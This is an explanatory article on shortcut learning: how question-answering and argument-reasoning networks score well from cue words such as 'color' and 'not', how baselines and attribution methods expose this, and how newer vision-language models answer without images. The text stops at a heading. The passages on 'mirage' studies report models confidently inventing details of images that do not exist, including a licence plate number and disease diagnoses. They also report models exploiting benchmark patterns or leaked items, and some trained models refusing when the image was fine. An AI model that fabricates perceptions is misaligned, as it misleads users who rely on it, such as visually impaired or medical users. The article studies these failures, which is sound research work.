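# Single-word cues in argument tasks and visual question answering: what early tests of deep networks showed

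## The two tasks and what it means to rely on a cue word

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Engineers show it many inputs paired with right answers, adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match, and then score it on new examples. Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups removed most of the input before scoring and found that networks with good results kept much of their accuracy. In one standard example, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* that a network for answering questions about pictures kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only question word left. In another, Niven and Kao (2019) traced a network's success on an argument test to cue words such as "not" in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*.

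The two tasks are quite different, although people often cite their results together. A score of 50% is respectable in visual question answering but no better than guessing in the argument task.

### Questions about pictures

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image, usually in one or a few words. Much of the early work used a dataset that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built in *VQA*, with three questions about each of 204,721 photographs. They wanted questions that nobody could answer without the picture, so they asked paid online workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary smart robot but that anyone looking at the image could answer easily. A typical question is "How many slices of pizza are there?" Ten other workers then answered each question, and nearly nine in ten of their answers were a single word.

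Visual question answering allows any answer, but these networks were built to choose from a long, fixed list. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most common answers, which covered about 83% of the answers people had given. The network in the "color" experiment, from Kazemi and Elqursh's *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), used 3,000, which covered 92%. A network cannot get a question right if the correct answer is not on its list.

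The 2015 design has two channels. An image network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs turns the picture into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a question network turns the words into another list. For the question network, both teams used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state, so that the final state can represent the whole sentence. The 2015 network then brings both lists to the same length, multiplies them number by number, and passes the product to a classifier, which gives each candidate answer a probability. Kazemi and Elqursh added a step in which the question affects how heavily each region of the image counts. Both networks estimate P(a | I, q), the probability of answer a given image I and question q, and output the answer with the highest probability.

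Nothing in this design forces the classifier to use both the image and the question. If the question alone is enough for a good guess, training reinforces guessing without the image.

Scoring needs some care because ten people rarely agree. Agrawal and colleagues score an answer by this rule:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Three matching people earn the network full marks, two earn two thirds and one earns a third. Before comparing, the scoring program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and drops punctuation and articles. After that only an exact match counts, so "happy" earns nothing if all ten people wrote "joyful". (In the official version the program averages the formula over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which gives an answer with exactly three supporters 0.9 and one with four supporters the full mark.)

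The scoring rule is strict about wording, and even people looking at the picture score only 83.30%. But the rule allows for disagreement, which helps anyone who guesses. If six people answer "yes" and four answer "no", both answers earn full marks. About 59% of the yes/no answers in the training data are "yes", yet a program that always says "yes" scores 70.81% on the yes/no questions of the test. The generous scoring probably accounts for most of that gap.

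### Arguments with a missing step

Niven and Kao illustrate the second task with the advice "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella." The claim is that you should take an umbrella, and the reason is that it is raining. The reason supports the claim because of a usually unstated assumption that it is bad to get wet. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such an assumption a warrant. If the warrant were instead that it is good to get wet, the rain would be a reason to leave the umbrella at home.

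Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) turned that reversal into a test in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*. Each item in their task, ARCT, gives a claim, a reason, a little context about the debate, and two candidate warrants. The task is to pick the warrant that leads from the reason to the claim, rather than the one that leads from the same reason to the opposite claim. In one item, the claim is that it should be illegal to declaw your cat, and the reason is that cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The right warrant is that most house cats face enemies, and the wrong one is that most house cats don't.

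The correct warrant need not be true or even sensible. Another item argues that marijuana isn't a gateway drug because milk isn't one, even though most people drink milk as children. The correct choice is "milk is similar to marijuana", which is a bad analogy, but the argument depends on it. The task is to identify what an argument assumes, which people can often do even when they disagree with the argument.

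Habernal and colleagues took their arguments from reader comments in a debate section of the *New York Times*, paid online workers to write the warrants, and ended with 1,970 items. The score is the share of items answered correctly, and random guessing would score about half.

The network in the "not" result is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, using the words on both sides, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task they wanted it to do.

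ARCT is easy to confuse with argument detection, which means deciding whether a sentence states an argument or part of one. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) gives the example "Students should study, because it improves grades", which should be labeled "argument". A notice that an event will have a webcast should not get that label. Detection requires spotting the words that make a sentence an argument, while ARCT starts with an argument and requires supplying what its author left out.

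Researchers in the field treat argument detection and argument reasoning as separate tasks. *Scientia Potentia Est* (Lauscher, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2021), a survey of computational work on argument, distinguishes mining arguments, which includes detection, from reasoning over them. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent collection of 46 tasks for large language models that still includes the ARCT data, classified as "warrant identification" under reasoning. Habernal and colleagues themselves put argument mining outside the scope of their paper.

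The "not" result therefore concerns the choice between two warrants, and it is not evidence that a network finds arguments in a text by looking for "not". Short summaries make this unclear. The widely read overview *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) says BERT uses the word to find "the correct line of argumentation", which a newcomer could take to mean either task.

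### Cues, usual answers and a fair comparison

A cue word is a word whose presence predicts the right answer in a dataset without settling the question. A "not" in a warrant cannot show that the warrant fits the argument. In the item about cats, for example, the wrong warrant contains the negation. The word can still help a network if, over many items, it appears more often in the correct warrant.

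VQA has a related weakness called the language prior, which means that a type of question tends to have one usual answer, whatever the image shows. Agrawal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?", which anyone can answer with "yellow" without seeing the image. A word like "color" works as a cue because it marks a type of question that has a few common answers.

Reading through a dataset will not reveal this, because a question like the banana one is perfectly good on its own. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people read examples one by one, while such patterns exist only in the aggregate. Researchers look for them with a reduced-input test, in which the network gets only part of the input, such as the question without the image or the warrants without the argument. In the version Feng and colleagues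 describe, the researcher removes the same part of the input from every training and test example, then trains and tests a new network on what remains. Researchers can also take a network that is already trained and cut the input only at test time. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) did this with longer and longer openings of each question. Training a new network shows what can be learned from the partial input, whereas cutting the input only at test time shows how a particular network behaves when words are missing.

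Either way, the test yields a number that needs to be compared with something. To see why, suppose there are 100 questions about pictures, and each answer is marked right or wrong.

| Kind of question | Questions | Commonest answer | Questions it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 40 | yes | 26 |
| Contains "color" | 30 | white | 12 |
| How many | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Anything else | 10 | none occurs twice | 1 |

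Suppose a network given the full questions and the pictures answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A rule that answers "white" if the question contains "color" and "yes" otherwise gets 12 + 26 = 38 right without using the pictures. That is several hundred times better than picking at random from a list of 1,000 answers, which would get about 0.1 questions right on average. The rule also reaches 63% of the network's accuracy, a comparison that can make it sound as if one word accounts for most of the network's accuracy.

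But answering "yes" to all hundred questions, without reading anything, gets 26 right. This is the constant-answer baseline, the accuracy reached by giving the most common answer to every item, and it is already 43% of the network's score. Reading the word "color" adds 12 right answers, which is a fifth of the network's 60, or about a third of the distance from 26 to 60. Measuring from zero would credit the word with all 38, including the 26 that come from how often the answer happens to be "yes".

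In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%, about half of what their best network reached on the same questions (57.75%). A network that kept half its accuracy on reduced input would therefore have done no better on that dataset than a program that always answers "yes". Giving the most common answer for each type of question raised the score to 37.54%.

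For ARCT the comparison is simpler. Niven and Kao count a cue as useful if it points to the right answer more than 1/m of the time, where m is the number of possible answers. With two warrants in random order, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the accuracy of always giving the same answer. The same formula would be a poor guide for VQA, because 1,000 possible answers would put the threshold at 0.1%, while always answering "yes" is right about 30% of the time.

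A network may or may not come to depend on a cue in the data. If it does, it has learned what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark but fails when the task stays the same and the data change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were moved elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. The one-word rule above would fail in much the same way. If the thirty "color" questions were asked about photographs of blue things instead, the rule would lose the 12 right answers it got on them.

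The score on the original kind of picture could not have exposed any of this. Geirhos and colleagues note at least three rules that separate their stars from their moons: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A network using any of these rules would pass the usual test. They concede that which rule the test was meant to reward depends on who is judging, although people tend to have firm views about it.

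A person would also use part of the one-word rule. Anyone who hears "color" in a question expects the answer to be a colour, but no sighted person would then say "white" without looking. A network's right answers may come partly from sensible inferences and partly from habits learned from the dataset, and its accuracy does not show how much comes from each. The recurring question in the work on "color" and "not" is whether a network reaches its right answers by a rule a person would recognise.

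## Answering without the picture, or with half the question

The plainest reduced-input test for visual question answering takes away the picture. Agrawal and colleagues ran it in the same 2015 paper that introduced the VQA dataset. They trained several networks on the questions alone and one on the photographs alone, then compared them with the full two-channel design. These are their scores in percent, with a breakdown by kind of answer:

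| What the program gets | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "yes") | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| The type of question (usual answer for that type) | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| The question, LSTM | 48.76 | 78.20 | 35.68 | 26.59 |
| The question, deeper LSTM | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| The photograph | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Both, deeper LSTM | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

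(The deeper network passes the question through two LSTM layers instead of one.)

The network given only the photograph was slightly less accurate than always answering "yes", since without the question it had no information about whether the answer should be a number, a colour or a "yes". The deeper question-only network reached 87% of the full network's accuracy and was more accurate than people who answered without seeing the photographs. The full network scored 28 points higher than always answering "yes", and the question alone accounted for almost 21 of those points, or 74%.

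The photograph raised accuracy by about 2 points on yes/no and number questions and by 13 on everything else. Agrawal and colleagues also compared networks with and without the photograph by the opening words of the question. On "what color" questions, the photograph raised accuracy from 33.37% to 43.53%. It made no difference on "is there" questions, and on "how many" questions the network did better without it, at 43.78% against 40.33%. The image channel describes the scene as a whole, which helps with a question like "What sport" but apparently not with counting.

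Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) found much the same in *Ask Your Neurons*. They used an older dataset, DAQUAR, which has 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of rooms. Their best network got 19.43% of the answers right with the photograph and 17.15% without it. On a smaller version of the dataset, limited to 37 kinds of object, the best scores were 34.68% with the photograph and 32.32% without it. That version has only 297 test questions, so the gap is about seven questions. A variant of the network trained to give answers of several words did worse on the smaller version with the photograph than without it.

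In a longer version of the paper, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016) suggest viewing such language biases as learned common sense. That view fits some of the usual answers in VQA better than others.

### Where the usual answers came from

Most bananas are yellow, and a network that picks this up has learned something about bananas. But other answers are common only because Agrawal and colleagues had workers write the questions while looking at the picture.

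Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) describe the effect in *Making the V in VQA Matter* and rebalanced the dataset because of it. People ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when they can see a clock tower, so the answer to VQA questions that start with "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. A program that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%. (VQA's scoring rule is lenient, so the share of people who answered "yes" may be lower.) For "Is the man standing", the usual answer is "no", in 69% of cases.

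Some answers are also especially common for questions with more possible answers. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" is right for 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". *Yin and Yang*, an earlier paper on the same problem by Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), reports that "white" is right for 23% of those starting with "What color are the". These patterns presumably reflect both the photographs in the collection and what people find worth asking about them.

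It matters which of these rules a network has learned. Agrawal and colleagues hoped such systems would help visually impaired people, who would be asking about a picture they had not seen. They might well ask about a clock tower that isn't there, and a network that followed the rule about clocks would mislead them. The rule about bananas would still be useful to them.

### How early in the question the answer settles

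*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* kept the picture and shortened the question instead. It used three already-trained networks. One was the 2015 design, which scored 54.13% on the validation questions. Another used attention, giving more weight to some image regions and question words than to others, and scored 57.02%. The third, MCB, won the 2016 VQA challenge and scored 60.36%.

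The researchers gave each network the photograph and a growing opening of the question, first no words at all, then "How", then "How many", and so on to the end. At each length they recorded how accurate the network was and how often it already gave the answer it would give to the full question. The results at half length were:

| Network | Answers already the same as for the full question | Share of full accuracy | Share of the accuracy above always "yes" |
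|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 design | 40% | 68% | about 35% |
| With attention | 49% | 74% | about 50% |
| MCB | 45% | 67% | about 40% |

The last column, calculated from published figures, shows how far each network scored above 27.38%, which Goyal and colleagues give as the score for always answering "yes" on the validation questions. Given the photograph and only half the question, the networks kept between a third and a half of that margin, much less than one would expect from "68%" or "74%".

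An answer that settles early can be reasonable. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the 2015 network gave "umbrellas", "shadow" and "kite" for the first three openings. At "What type of surface" it switched to "grass", which was correct, and kept that answer for the rest of the question. A person looking at the photograph could also have answered at that point. The early answer to "How many different directions are the benches facing?" is harder to defend. The network answered "2" after "How many", and no later word changed that. The most common human answer was 3, but the network earned 90% of full marks because three of the ten people had said "2".

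The networks needed the fewest words for yes/no questions. The network with attention reached its final accuracy after the first few words, and the 2015 design did so after about a third of the question. Always answering "yes" already scores about 70% on such questions, so the later words could add little accuracy.

The researchers also removed one class of words at a time. Dropping question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, possibly because the network uses them to determine what kind of answer to give. Dropping pronouns changed the fewest. For yes/no questions, though, adjectives mattered most, probably because many such questions are about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?". For questions whose answer was neither a number nor yes or no, nouns mattered most.

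In another test they kept the question fixed and changed the photograph. They took 263 questions, each of which occurs with at least 25 different images, and counted how often a network repeated an answer. For 56% of these questions, the 2015 design gave the same answer on at least half of the images. The figure was 42% for the network with attention and 40% for MCB. Repetition alone doesn't prove that a network ignores the image, since a person who looked carefully at every photograph would also repeat an answer that is usually right. For example, the workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow.

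Giving the same answer for different images also improved the networks' scores on this dataset. On questions where a network gave one answer for just over half of the images, the first two networks were 2 to 3 points more accurate than their averages over the whole validation set, and MCB was almost 13 points more accurate.

### The no-image test on newer models

The successors of these networks are vision-language models, large language models that also accept images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the no-image test on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. It removed the images from six benchmarks, covering college subjects, videos, radiology, microscopy and general medicine, without changing the prompts. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The figure ranged from 60%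 to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the high end.

The models often answered as if they had seen an image, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, all the models tested confidently described visual details, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number for a Texas licence plate. When asked for diagnoses from missing scans and skin photographs, it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result.

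The 70 to 80% is a raw ratio, and most of the questions were multiple choice. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes/no questions. Tossing a coin there would "keep" two thirds of the accuracy of a model that gets 75% right. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Same Reward, Different Skills* and propose a correction:

share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

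They tested it on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The raw ratios were almost the same on two benchmarks: 0.83 on BLINK, which tests visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which has maths problems with diagrams. After the correction, they were 0.27 and 0.66. One benchmark depends on its images much more than the other, which the raw ratios didn't show.

The counts in *Mirage* allow the same calculation for MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of the questions correctly with images and 47.9% (829 of 1,730) without them. The raw ratio is 63%, but it falls to 45% after subtracting the 25% that random guessing would give from both scores. The headline figure is therefore exaggerated, though the model kept nearly half of its above-chance accuracy on this benchmark without images.

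Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images, so a high score without them depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, which looks like luck on questions with two plausible answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points on the easiest version of a new benchmark when the image was missing.

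The chest X-ray experiment in *Mirage* shows that a model can do well on a visual benchmark without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the hidden test questions, it beat all the much larger vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

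Like the 2015 question-only network, this model answers without seeing the image, but it is much better at processing text. The comparison with radiologists favours the model, because it had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions and they presumably had not. It had learned patterns in this set of questions, which would be useless for an X-ray that came without a question. Its result shows that a high score on ReXVQA does not prove that a model can interpret X-rays.

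Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and unchanged in 2. They infer that the model has two ways of working, and that when it answers as if the image were there, it can use patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess.

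That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The added instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, and a change of wording can shift scores by itself. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism. The practical consequence is easier to defend. Benchmark builders often ask a model to guess to find questions that don't need the image, and this check will miss some of them.

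### Different cues from those of 2015

The 2015 networks learned their usual answers from thousands of training questions in the same dataset. A large language model can answer questions without the picture even if it hasn't trained on that dataset, because it has already learned many facts from other text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found a benchmark question about the capital of Nebraska, which can be answered without a map. Another question asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle", so the answer is in its wording.

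Background knowledge explains why images matter more in some subjects than in others. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, to test a version of the language model GLM-5.2 with added vision. In accounting, where the image often contains figures that the question does not repeat, accuracy rose from 36.7% without images to 56.7% with them. In art, it fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. With about thirty questions per subject, that drop amounts to two questions and is probably noise, but the images clearly weren't helping.

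Knowing art history is different from learning the VQA rule that "How many" means "2". The knowledge is true and useful, and the mistake is using the question to measure vision. But some of the newer cues resemble the old ones. One task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* asks what created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flash flood or a mudflow, and cited uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence. The person who wrote the question had seen the picture and described part of it in the question, as the VQA workers did when they asked about clock towers.

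Leaked test items are another newer problem. Public benchmark questions and answers can end up in the huge collections of text and images used to train models. A model may then recall an answer it would otherwise need the image to find. The main example in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) is Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and 44.8% with them. The language model it was built from scored 25.7%. The paper attributes the 17.9-point difference between the two models' scores without images to questions that leaked into the training with images.

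Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. The same paper tested the language model again after showing it two worked examples, which reduces refusals and badly formatted answers, and its score rose to 35.1%. Roughly half of the jump may therefore come from learning how to answer this kind of question. Similarly, Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark. The model may have memorized particular questions, or just the style of the test.

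Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that two processes are at work inside the models, one that answers from the text alone and one that forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. Then they trained simple classifiers to predict this label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. The classifiers did best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few hints, and worse on benchmarks with more informative text. They take this as a sign of two mechanisms, but present it as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work. Their label is also rough, because a model that does use the image would still give the same answer both times if the image supported the answer it gave without it.

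### Why training lets a model ignore the image

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* conceded in 2016 that the networks' habits were in some sense correct, because networks are trained to match the statistics of their dataset. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues made this claim precise in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026.

The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is small when a model gives the right answer a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Take the best possible model that uses both question and image, and the best possible model that never uses the image. The difference between their average penalties is

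L(question only) − L(question and image) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known.

If 98% of the answers to a VQA question are "yes", a perfect view of the image can lower the average training loss by at most 0.14 bits per question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, it can lower the loss by a full bit, about seven times as much. A network that answered every question about clocks from the text alone would have only a slightly higher training loss than one that also used the image.

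The equation shows only that training permits such a model, not that training produces one. Ahmed and colleagues argue that vision-language models rely more on text than on images because their language part starts out so well trained. On the team's own test questions, from ten domains, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image 46.1% of the time. That figure rises with the number of models tried, so every individual model may have scored well below it. The gain from adding the image ranged from about 1 point in one domain to 77 in another.

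Ahmed and colleagues' second point is that ordinary training data contain no questions with a blank or wrong picture, so training doesn't establish what a model should do with one. They suppose that the model fills in the kind of picture that usually goes with the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the imaginary scans in *Mirage* so often showed disease.

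To correct this, they added blank and mismatched pictures to the training data and made refusal the right response. They tried it in 15 training runs on ten models. Before the training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of the blank or mismatched pictures, and afterwards to between 3% and 18%. However, the trained models sometimes refused when the picture was fine, in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four runs of one model.

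Ye and colleagues tested more directly what a model learns from its training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Normal training raised its accuracy by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. When they replaced every training diagram with a plain grey rectangle but kept the real diagrams in the test, accuracy still rose by 12.5 points, about half as much. With a larger model, training on grey rectangles produced nearly four fifths of the normal gain.

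They then wrote problems that could not be answered from the text alone. Each showed labelled points on a grid and asked something like "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Many of the scenes were paired with a nearly identical scene that had a different answer, so no single answer to the question could be right for both. After 30 training steps with real images, the larger model's accuracy on new and more crowded scenes rose from 42.5% to 74%, and after 100 steps it reached 87.5%. Thirty steps with grey rectangles in place of the images produced almost no improvement.

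## The word "color" in a visual question answering network

Shortening a question shows how much of it a network needs, but not which words it uses. Mudrakarta and colleagues tried to identify those words using a copy of the network that Kazemi and Elqursh had built the year before. The copy scored 61.1% on the validation questions of the original VQA dataset. They changed only the questions.

Kazemi and Elqursh report their network's answers to the question "What color is the ball?" for one photograph. The five most likely were "red and white" (33%), "red" (22%), "white and red" (19%), "white" (17%) and "red, white" (1%). All are colours, so the network had got the kind of answer to give from the question. The choice of red and white presumably came from the photograph. Mudrakarta and colleagues wanted to know which words determine the kind of answer, and whether the rest of the question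 matters.

### Giving each word a share of the answer

The VQA study used integrated gradients, an attribution method that assigns each input word a number for how much it contributed to the network's answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and Sundararajan and Taly also worked on the VQA study.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It fails as a measure of that input's importance when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

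Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input, called the baseline, to the real input. For VQA, Mudrakarta and colleagues used the same photograph and an empty question as the baseline, with filler in place of every word. The network represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, so there are points between the filler and "color" even though no word corresponds to them.

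The attribution of input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the probability of the network's answer, x is the real question, x' is the empty one, and α is the position on the line between them, from 0 at the empty question to 1 at the real one. In the example where the output levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

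A small example with two words shows how the credit is divided. Suppose a question contains "color" and "bench", and that one number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present) stands for each word. Let the probability of the answer "white" be

F = 0.1 + 0.6c + 0.2cb

where c stands for "color" and b for "bench". The empty question gives "white" a probability of 0.1, and the full question gives it 0.9. On the straight path, c and b both equal α. The gradient for "color" is then 0.6 + 0.2α, which averages 0.7, and the gradient for "bench" is 0.2α, which averages 0.1. So "color" gets 0.7 and "bench" gets 0.1. Together they make 0.8, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

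Deleting one word at a time would give a different result. Without "color" the probability falls by 0.8, and without "bench" it falls by 0.2. These drops add up to 1.0, more than the whole rise, because each includes the part of the rise that requires both words. Integrated gradients splits that part evenly between the two words here.

A program adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points instead of solving the integral. With four points, the two words in the example get 0.725 and 0.125, which total 0.05 too much. With twenty points, the excess is 0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in the output.

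Because the photograph is the same at both ends of the path, all of the change in the network's output is attributed to the words, so the attributions cannot show how much the photograph contributed. *Multimodal VQA Interpret*, a tutorial for the Captum software library of attribution methods, applies integrated gradients to the same network design but starts from a blank image as well as an empty question, so the photograph and the words both receive attributions.

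Keeping the photograph also meant that, for some questions, the network gave the same answer when the question was empty. This left little change to explain, so Mudrakarta and colleagues omitted these questions from the attributions. The answer to many of them was probably "yes", the most common answer in the dataset. If so, words typical of yes/no questions may rank lower than they should.

### Deleting every word but "color"

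Most of the words with high attributions were general words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing". Nouns central to a question's meaning often had very low attributions. Mudrakarta and colleagues devised what they call an overstability test to measure how much the network relied on a few words. A network is overstable if its answers stay the same when the meaning of the question changes.

They first found the word with the highest attribution in each question, then ranked all words by how often they came top. They kept only the first few words of the ranking, deleted all others from every validation question, and measured the network's accuracy with the photographs still provided. They repeated this with longer and longer lists, from no words to 5,305.

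With "color" as the only word left, the network kept more than 50% of its original accuracy. The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", and accuracy rose almost steadily as words were added. With no words, the network kept about 44.3% of its original accuracy.

In the one-word test, "What color is the bus?" became "color", and "Is the man standing?" became an empty question. Agrawal and colleagues report that 8.98% of VQA questions start with "what color". A few more contain the word elsewhere, such as "What is the color of the fire hydrant?" The network therefore got a photograph and no words for roughly nine questions in ten, so the finding that one word is "enough" mostly reflects how it answered empty questions.

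### How much the word adds

The percentages above are shares of 61.1%. In absolute terms they look like this:

| What the network or program gets | Accuracy | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and full question | 61.1% | 100% |
| Photograph and "color", where it occurs | at least 30.6% | more than 50% |
| Photograph and empty question | about 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Nothing (always "yes") | 27.38% | 44.8% |

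The last score is the constant-answer baseline from Goyal and colleagues. A program that ignores both the photograph and the question can therefore achieve most of the "half". Compared with an empty question, "color" adds about 3.5 points and the full question adds 34, so by that measure the word accounts for about a tenth of the network's gain from the full question.

Always answering "yes" scores as well as the network does on empty questions, so that score doesn't support what Mudrakarta and colleagues took it as a sign of, that the network relies largely on the image. A network could reach 27% by giving varied answers based on the photographs or by saying "yes" to nearly everything, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, the 2015 design scored even lower, 24%, with a photograph and no words.

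The 3.5 points tell us more, because they must come from the questions that contain "color". All other questions were empty in both tests and contributed the same amount to both scores. If s is the share of questions with the word, then

3.5 points = s × (accuracy with "color" − accuracy with nothing)

where both accuracies are for the "color" questions only. With s at 9%, the difference in brackets is about 39 points. An empty question probably seldom leads the network to name a colour, so its accuracy on these questions without any words should be close to zero. That puts its accuracy with "color" and the photograph at roughly 39%.

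The simpler 2015 network scored about 33% on "what color" questions without the photograph and 44% with it. A similar network scored 48.61% when given a human-written caption instead of the photograph. The 39% estimate falls between the first two scores, which might suggest that the photograph made only a small difference.

But the 2015 network also had the rest of the question, where a word like "banana" narrows down the colour. When "color" is the only word left, all these questions are identical, so without the photograph the network would have to give the same colour for all of them. "White", the most common colour in the count by Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, is right for only 23% of questions that start with "What color are the". VQA's lenient scoring might raise that figure somewhat, but 39% is still well above it. The network probably used "color" to limit its answers to colours and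 the photograph to choose among them.

Small changes in the inputs change this estimate a lot. It becomes 35% if 10% of questions contain the word, and 46% if the network kept 51% of its accuracy instead of 50%. The 2015 scores are also only loosely comparable, because they come from a weaker network and a different part of the dataset.

A similar calculation for "many" suggests that "color" is not special. "How many" questions make up 10.28% of the dataset, and Goyal and colleagues report that "2" is the right answer to 39% of them. If the network answered "2" whenever "many" was the only word left, it would gain about 4 points over its accuracy on the empty question and reach about 51% of its original accuracy. The ranking put "color" first because it most often had the highest attribution in a question, which does not necessarily make it the most useful word to keep.

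Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that general words like these determine the type of answer, and that the network then picks one of a few answers of that type for the image. The estimate for "color" fits this account. The account also makes the behaviour seem less strange, since a person who heard only "color" and saw a photograph of a red bus might well say "red".

### Changing the meaning without changing the answer

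Tests that delete words from questions all leave fragments that nobody would ask. Mudrakarta and colleagues also tried questions of normal length with altered words. Their main example pairs a photograph of a building with the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The network correctly answered "very". According to the attributions, it relied on only a few words, including "how" and "bricks".

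They then changed words with low attributions, and the network also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, how soon they were fading, and how fast they were speaking. The question about spherical bricks is the most informative because it has a sensible answer, and "very" is wrong. The question about speaking bricks has no right answer, and the network cannot indicate that unless one of its 3,000 answers does.

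To see how common this is, they replaced the subject of each question with a word that the network consistently ignored, so a question about a dog might become a question about a tweet. They tried ten such words, including "childhood", "copyrights", "mornings" and "tweet", and averaged the results. Among the questions the network had answered correctly, 75.6% got the same answer after the change.

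The 75.6% includes many answers that would have stayed the same by chance or because the photograph made the subject easy to guess. About 38% of VQA questions have a yes/no answer, and Kazemi and Elqursh report 82.2% accuracy on those, against 64.5% overall, on one of the VQA test sets. Yes/no questions therefore make up roughly half of the network's correct answers. A network that answered the altered yes/no questions at random would repeat its original answer half the time. If the photograph shows one large object, that object is a reasonable guess for what a garbled question is about. The result still shows that the network often doesn't need the subject.

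### Adding words that mean nothing

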